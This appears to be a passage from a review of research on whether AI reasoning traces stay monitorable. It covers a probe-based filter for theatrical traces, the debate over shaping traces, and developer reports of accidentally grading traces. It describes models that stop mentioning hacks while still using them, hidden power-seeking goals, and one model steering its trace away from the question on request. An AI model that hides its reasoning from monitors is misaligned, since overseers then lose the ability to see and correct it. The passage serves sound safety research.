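Suppose two of four samples are right, and one of those two has a long theatrical ending. Plain GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of 1. With the filter, the concise right answer gets 1.73, the theatrical one gets 0 and the two wrong ones get −0.58 each. Training ignores the theatrical sample, as filtered imitation would, instead of penalising it.

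Parekh and Goyal trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on four tasks, with eight samples per problem. The first two columns of numbers show the share of traces that the probe flagged or, for tool use, the average share of each trace that it flagged.

| Task | Flagged, GRPO | Flagged, with filter | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
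| LiveCodeBench | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

The paper reports these results as reductions of 11% to 100%, but the 100% is a fall from three flagged traces to none out of 500. Only the programming result is both large and clear. On the programming task, GPT-4.1 rated 73% of the filtered model's traces faithful, compared with 49% of the ordinary model's, without seeing the probe's scores. A length penalty made traces shorter but raised the flagged share to 37.4%, so the filter did more than select short traces.

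The effect on programming accuracy is unclear. The filtered model peaked higher during training, at 37% against 30%, but at the end it solved 24 of the 131 test problems and the ordinary model solved 28. Parekh and Goyal ran each version once, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In the ordinary model, the most theatrical third of programming traces were right about 33% of the time and the least theatrical third about 9%, so the filter may also have discarded useful successes.

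The model doesn't seem to have learned to fool the probe. After training, the frozen probe still perfectly separated theatrical traces from the rest on programming problems, when checked against new forced answers. Because the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, training could change its score only by changing the text.

This is encouraging for filters on padding, but it doesn't carry over to filters on stated hacks. Once a model stops restating a finished answer, that padding is gone, whereas a model that stops mentioning a hack may still use it. Parekh and Goyal also didn't test whether the visible steps caused the answer, which they distinguish from what they measured.

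### Shaping traces or leaving them alone

Some researchers think developers should shape traces in certain ways. They argue that training on outputs alone can't control why a model behaves well, and that the trace offers a rare chance to influence its reasons. For example, a developer might select traces in which the model reasons from the rules it is meant to follow. One supporter leans towards supervised fine-tuning over reinforcement learning for this. Another would accept reinforcement learning or rejection sampling, because both mostly strengthen something the model already does, but would rather not train on rewritten traces. The second supporter would also shape traces early in training, when the model knows less about its own situation.

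They disagree on what to select for. The one who leans towards fine-tuning would also filter out traces that use words in strange senses. The other would prefer to take the risk only for something as important as instilling good goals, not to make traces look nicer.

Supporters of leaving traces alone argue that an unshaped trace is evidence about the model. If training selects traces that sound well-intentioned, researchers can no longer tell a model with good intentions from one that has stopped mentioning bad ones. Even supervised training on traces from a monitorable model might teach the next model that its traces should look good. Supporters also hope that if every developer left traces alone, people could keep reading the most capable models' reasoning for some years and use that time to study how misaligned behaviour arises.

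Whether shaping the trace is justified depends largely on what the developer selects for. Repetition and mixed languages are properties of the text, so a filter that removes them fixes the problem. Statements about hints, hacks or goals describe something beyond the text, and a filter can remove them without changing what they describe. The arguments for shaping are therefore strongest for readability and weakest for the intentions that are most important to monitor.

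### What developers disclose about their own training

OpenAI calls preserving the monitorability of traces a core research goal. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, it says it is fairly confident that no significant part of the training graded traces directly. Yet Astra's traces were less informative than its predecessor's, and Astra had far more control over them. OpenAI measured control by asking models to follow an instruction about how to write the trace, such as avoiding certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its trace and then answered correctly.

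This control grew markedly during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. Spillover from rewards on outputs could be part of the cause, but so could greater ability, since control rose along with the capacity to solve problems without a trace. OpenAI is still investigating. It says it won't accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises.

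Developers have also exposed traces to graders by accident. OpenAI built a system to detect this and found that it had happened with several recent models. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, partly because its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

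Redwood Research mostly agreed, but pointed out that such a score could miss a rare effect. Suppose a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected traces and the grader penalizes only those. That is 15 trajectories per million, too few to change a general score, but in a very large training run it might be enough to teach the model never to mention the goal. Redwood considered a serious effect of this kind unlikely, and added that spillover from outputs, and training on the outputs of earlier models, could plausibly matter more than the accident did.

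Anthropic's accidents were larger. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the reward function had access to the trace in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The post proposes an easy test for such errors, which is to change only the trace in a sample and check whether the reward changes.

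In the post, Redwood Research also guesses that Claude's traces reveal considerably less of the model's reasoning than those of OpenAI's models, mainly because Claude doesn't strongly distinguish its trace from its output and sometimes thinks in the output, and less because of the accidents. Training on outputs may therefore affect the trace too. This would be parametric spillover in a deployed model, but the post includes no experiment to confirm it.

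Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a similar test of control over the trace. Mythos 5.1 showed more control than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is harder to monitor. Mythos Preview is one of the models whose traces were exposed to the reward function by mistake. The same fault affected Opus 4.6, which showed less control, so exposure alone doesn't explain the difference.
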